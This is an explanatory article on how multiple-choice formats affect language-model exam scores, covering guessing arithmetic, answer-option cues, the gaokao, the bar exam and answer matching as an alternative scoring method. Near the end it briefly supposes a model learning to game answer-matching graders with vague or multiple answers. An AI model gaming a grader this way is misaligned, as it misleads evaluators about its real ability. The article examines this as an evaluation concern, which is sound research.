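The detailed results closest to the CET are from the English part of the 2024 gaokao. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o 141.5 out of 150, including full marks for reading and 35 out of 40 for writing. GLM4-9B, the weakest model, got 97. The CET is for older students and includes translation, so these scores are only a rough guide to how models would do on it.

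These scores also illustrate a problem that would matter more on the CET. All seven models received the full 30 marks for listening, including Mixtral, which can only process text. They must have had a transcript or received the marks automatically, so those marks do not measure listening. Without them, GPT-4o's score falls only from 94% to 93%, but GLM4-9B's falls from 65% to 56%.

Listening counts for 35% of the CET, so a model that earned full marks for listening and 56% on the rest of the paper would score 71% overall (0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 56). This score would overstate the model's English compared with a student's, because reading a transcript is much easier than following a recording.

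Even a fair raw mark on the CET would be hard to compare with students' results, because its scores are scaled to a maximum of 710 based on how a reference group of students performed. To place a model on that scale, an evaluator would need the official conversion for the exam paper used.

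## How many points exam habits can add to a score

A model's score on a multiple-choice exam includes lucky guesses as well as answers it knew. A simple formula roughly estimates the number of lucky guesses. It also gives an upper limit on how many points guessing and elimination could add to a whole exam such as the gaokao or the bar exam, where many marks come from questions without options.

### Known answers and lucky ones

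Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest at random among k options. Its accuracy A is

A = K + (1 − K)/k

which gives

K = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Blind guessing can account for much more of a weak score than of a strong one. With four options, a score of 40% implies that K is 0.20, so out of every 100 questions the model answered 20 without guessing and got another 20, half its score, by guessing. A score of 95% implies a K of about 0.93, with fewer than two correct guesses per 100 questions.

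A quicker way to get the same result is to start from the wrong answers. With four options, a random guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the number of lucky answers is about a third of the number of wrong ones. With k options and accuracy A, the lucky share is (1 − A)/(k − 1). The old SAT penalty of a quarter of a point per wrong answer used the same arithmetic for five options.

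The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, which can mislead in either direction. A model with a common misconception may do worse than a random guesser because it chooses the distractor written to reflect that misconception. A model with partial knowledge may do better than a random guesser because it can rule out some options.

Raman and colleagues use a measure, E, that already corrects for guessing in this way. E was positive for nearly every model, so blind guessing explains only part of what the answer options add to a score.

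### Eliminating options before guessing

If the model can rule out some wrong options on every question it doesn't know, k becomes the number of options left. The table shows how many percentage points of a score would then come from guessing.

| Score | Four options left | Three left | Two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 30 | Impossible |
| 70% | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |

A model that knew no answers but could narrow every question to two options would average 50% by guessing. A model that scores 70% might know anywhere from 40% to 60% of the answers, depending on how well it eliminates wrong options. But eliminating options usually takes some knowledge of the subject, so some of the points gained this way are deserved.

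Cues in the answer options can also improve a guess. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. On questions left out of this training, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%.

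If another model scored 70% on MMLU-Pro and guessed as well as Qwen3-4B did from the options alone, it would know only 49% of the answers. The other 21 points would come from cues, whereas blind guessing among ten options would add only about 3. The 21 points are close to a worst case, because Qwen3-4B had trained specifically for this task. Without that training, it scored 23% from the options, and guessing at that rate would add about 9 points. Chandak and colleagues note that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

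These results seem to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that, after correcting for chance, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options alone than from MMLU's. Both findings can be true if MMLU-Pro's options contain more cues but models need training to find most of them. Even so, reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored much higher, at 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options. Real exam papers probably offer fewer cues than this imitation, so the gaokao and bar exam estimates below cover only guessing and elimination.

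### The gaokao mathematics paper

The 2026 gaokao mathematics papers kept the 19-question layout, according to Guangming Daily's *高考数学难不难?快来看权威解析* (2026). *2026年全国 1卷高考数学真题(回忆版)*, a copy of Paper I reconstructed from memory, has eight multiple-choice questions with one right option, three with more than one, three fill-in questions and five long problems.

The copy of the 2026 paper doesn't show how many marks each question is worth. DataFunTalk's *Can AI Models Pass the Chinese Math Gaokao?* reports that in 2025, single-answer items were worth five marks each and multiple-answer items six. At those rates, the 2026 paper's single-answer items total 40 marks and its multiple-answer items 18. Adding five marks for each fill-in question gives the 73 marks that Zhidongxi counted as depending only on the final answer.

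A candidate who guesses at random earns a quarter of the 40 marks on average, or 10. On a multiple-answer item, suppose the candidate chooses one option, m of the four options are right, and each right option earns an equal share of the six marks. The average is then

(m/4) × (6/m) = 1.5 marks

however many options are right. Three such items add 4.5 marks, so someone who knows no mathematics can expect about 14.5 out of 150, or just under 10%.

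Elimination could raise this to about 26 marks, or 17% of the paper. A candidate who ruled out two wrong options on every single-answer item would average 20 marks on them. Ruling out one wrong option on each multiple-answer item and choosing one of the other three would add six more. Each multiple-answer item has at least two right options, so a candidate who ruled out two wrong ones would have solved it.

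Working backwards from the options could in principle earn all 58 marks on the multiple-choice items, but it requires real calculation. It can't earn the other 92 marks, because those questions have no options.

A strong model gains very little from guessing. One that averaged 95% on the single-answer items would gain about 0.7 of a mark. Luck can therefore explain little of the full marks that Zhidongxi reported for Yuanbao, although a model that didn't know one of the eight single-answer items would still guess it correctly one time in four. Luck affects weak candidates' scores more. Blind guessing on the eight items averages 10 marks, with a standard deviation of about six, so scores of 5 or 15 would be common.

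Guangming Daily reports that China's examinations authority also designed some of the 2026 questions to prevent candidates from scoring by applying formulas or guessing answers. The newspaper's examples are the final problems on Papers I and II, where candidates have to show their reasoning in several linked parts.

### The bar exam

On the Uniform Bar Examination, multiple choice is worth 200 of the 400 points. States set the pass mark at 260 or higher, so a perfect multiple-choice score alone is not enough to pass. Someone who knew no law would get an average of 50 of the 200 questions right by guessing. Ruling out one wrong option on every question would raise the average to 67, and ruling out two would raise it to 100.

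Examiners convert the number of right answers to a scaled score. Katz and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT imply that each extra right answer between ChatGPT's score and GPT-4's added about 0.77 points. On that basis, 100 right answers convert to about 117 points. To pass, a candidate with this score would need at least 143 of the 200 points for written work, slightly more than the 140 GPT-4 received.

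GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy of 75.7% implies about 16 lucky guesses, worth 12 or 13 points. Without them, its total of 297 would fall to about 285, still above every state's pass mark. Uncertainty about how strictly the researchers marked its written answers matters more than the lucky guesses.

### Comparisons with people

Human candidates averaged about 68% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. If they and GPT-4 both guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, the humans knew 57% of the answers and guessed about 21 questions correctly, five more than GPT-4. Removing correct guesses from both scores widens GPT-4's lead from about 8 percentage points to about 10. Random guessing always adds more to the weaker side's score because that side has more questions left to guess.

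Exam habits therefore inflate the model's lead only if it does better than people on questions whose answers it doesn't know. Suppose GPT-4 knew no more law than the average candidate, and that candidates guessed at random when they didn't know the answer. To reach 75.7%, GPT-4 would have needed to get 43% of the questions it didn't know right, instead of 25%. Some models did better than that on the questions about an invented gland, but language models wrote those questions, and professionally written bar exam questions probably contain fewer cues. Human candidates also eliminate options, so GPT-4 would have needed an even higher success rate to gain its whole lead this way.

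Even if better technique explained the whole lead, it would account for about 15 questions, or 12 of the 400 points.

Studies of SAT coaching suggest roughly how much training in technique helps people. Older studies that compared coached students with similar uncoached ones generally found average gains of about 30 points or less on the 400-to-1600 scale. If each of the current test's 98 questions were worth the same number of points, a 30-point gain would take two or three more right answers. This conversion is rough because the SAT is now adaptive and its scale is uneven. Coaching courses also teach mathematics and grammar, so technique alone presumably adds less.

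Coaching firms' before-and-after figures can exaggerate the benefit of coaching, since many students improve on a second attempt without a course. Subtracting 30 points from a model's SAT score would not make it fairly comparable with students' scores, because many of those students had coaching, and the model may have learned different techniques than they did.

Coaching also teaches time management, which matters less to a model that can reason for as long as it needs. *2026 年高考数学全国Ⅱ卷试题分析及教学启示* (He Gongping, 2026), by a mathematics teacher in Heilongjiang province, discusses a vector question on the 2026 gaokao that takes students two or three minutes using coordinates, but five seconds using a fact about the diagonals of a parallelogram.

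Another teacher there, Sui Ping (2026), in *2026 年全国高考数学二卷试题分析与高三备考策略研究*, advises students who score below 80 to concentrate on the first seven single-answer questions, two fill-in questions and the opening parts of the long problems, and to skip the final parts of the hardest ones. This plan could help a student reach 70 marks, but a model with enough time can attempt every question.

### Scoring written answers

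The comparison with people doesn't show whether a model with a high exam score is good at real work, where it usually has to produce an answer without a list of options. Similar concerns about multiple-choice tests predate AI. Chandak and colleagues credit Frederick J. Kelly with introducing multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick, objective alternative to marking essays. Kelly later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

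Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple-choice tests with answer matching. The model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

To compare scoring methods, the researchers used the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can reliably check written answers. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's π, which has the same form as the formula for K:

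π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results for answers by Qwen2.5-7B.

| Scoring method | π |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model marks each option true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches answers | 0.97 |
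| DeepSeek-V3 matches answers | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Having the model mark every option true or false gave about the right overall accuracy, 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but the questions counted as correct were often different. The averages were close because large errors in both directions roughly cancelled out.

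Cloze scoring can still be used to compare base models, where it reduced the advantage of format practice. But the low figure for cloze scoring shows that it can poorly predict which problems a model will solve when the model can write out its reasoning.

Mathematical answers are easy to compare, so the researchers also had people grade 800 responses from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. Qwen3-4B agreed with the human graders almost as closely as they agreed with one another. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini did worse when judging responses without a reference answer, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

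Answer matching also changed the ranking of the 17 models compared. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that proprietary models may do better because their developers optimise them for chat. If so, a customer who chose a chatbot by its multiple-choice scores could pick the wrong one.

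Removing the answer options from GPQA Diamond lowered scores by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60% without them. Guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score to 70%, so losing the chance to guess could account for about half of a 20-point drop. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the best score without options has since reached 77% in the GPQA comparison described earlier.

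Answer matching requires a second model, but it need not cost more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They typically solved the problem first and, if their answer wasn't listed, tried again or checked the options one by one.

The method doesn't suit every question. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were clear without the options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the original set and raised the proportion of science and mathematics questions. Matching also doesn't suit tasks such as translation or summarising, where many responses can be good.

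A model could also learn new tactics for this format, such as giving a vague answer or several answers, which the second model might accept. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious. They found no sign that the second models favoured their own answers, and rankings stayed similar when they used different second models.

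Raman and colleagues worry that using a model as a grader could introduce new biases. They suggest keeping multiple choice but having the model reason before it sees the options, then pick a letter as soon as it sees them. In their tests, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to written performance when the model did all its reasoning beforehand. However, models whose reasoning cannot be turned off can still exploit the options once they see them.

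### When the format lowers a score

Multiple choice can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives the wrong letter on a share f of the questions it knows, and guesses the rest among four options. Its accuracy is

A = K(1 − f) + (1 − K)/4

Format errors cancel lucky guesses when f = (1 − K)/(4K), where K is the share of answers the model knows and f is the share of those for which it gives the wrong letter. This happens at f = 25% for a model that knows half the answers, but at less than 3% for one that knows 90%. Faulty answer keys have the same effect, so a strong model's score can easily be lower than the share of answers it knows.

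A weak model can also lose points on multiple-choice questions if it hasn't learned to connect options with letters. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version lost points for this reason. Raman and colleagues, who study inflated scores, cite three papers as evidence that multiple choice can also lower scores.

People, too, lose marks because of the format. Sui reports that candidates often don't dare to select another option on the gaokao's multiple-answer items, and so miss marks. In the 2026 gaokao test by Yangcheng Evening News, some models solved hard written mathematics problems with methods from outside the school syllabus and risked losing marks for their working even when the answer was right.
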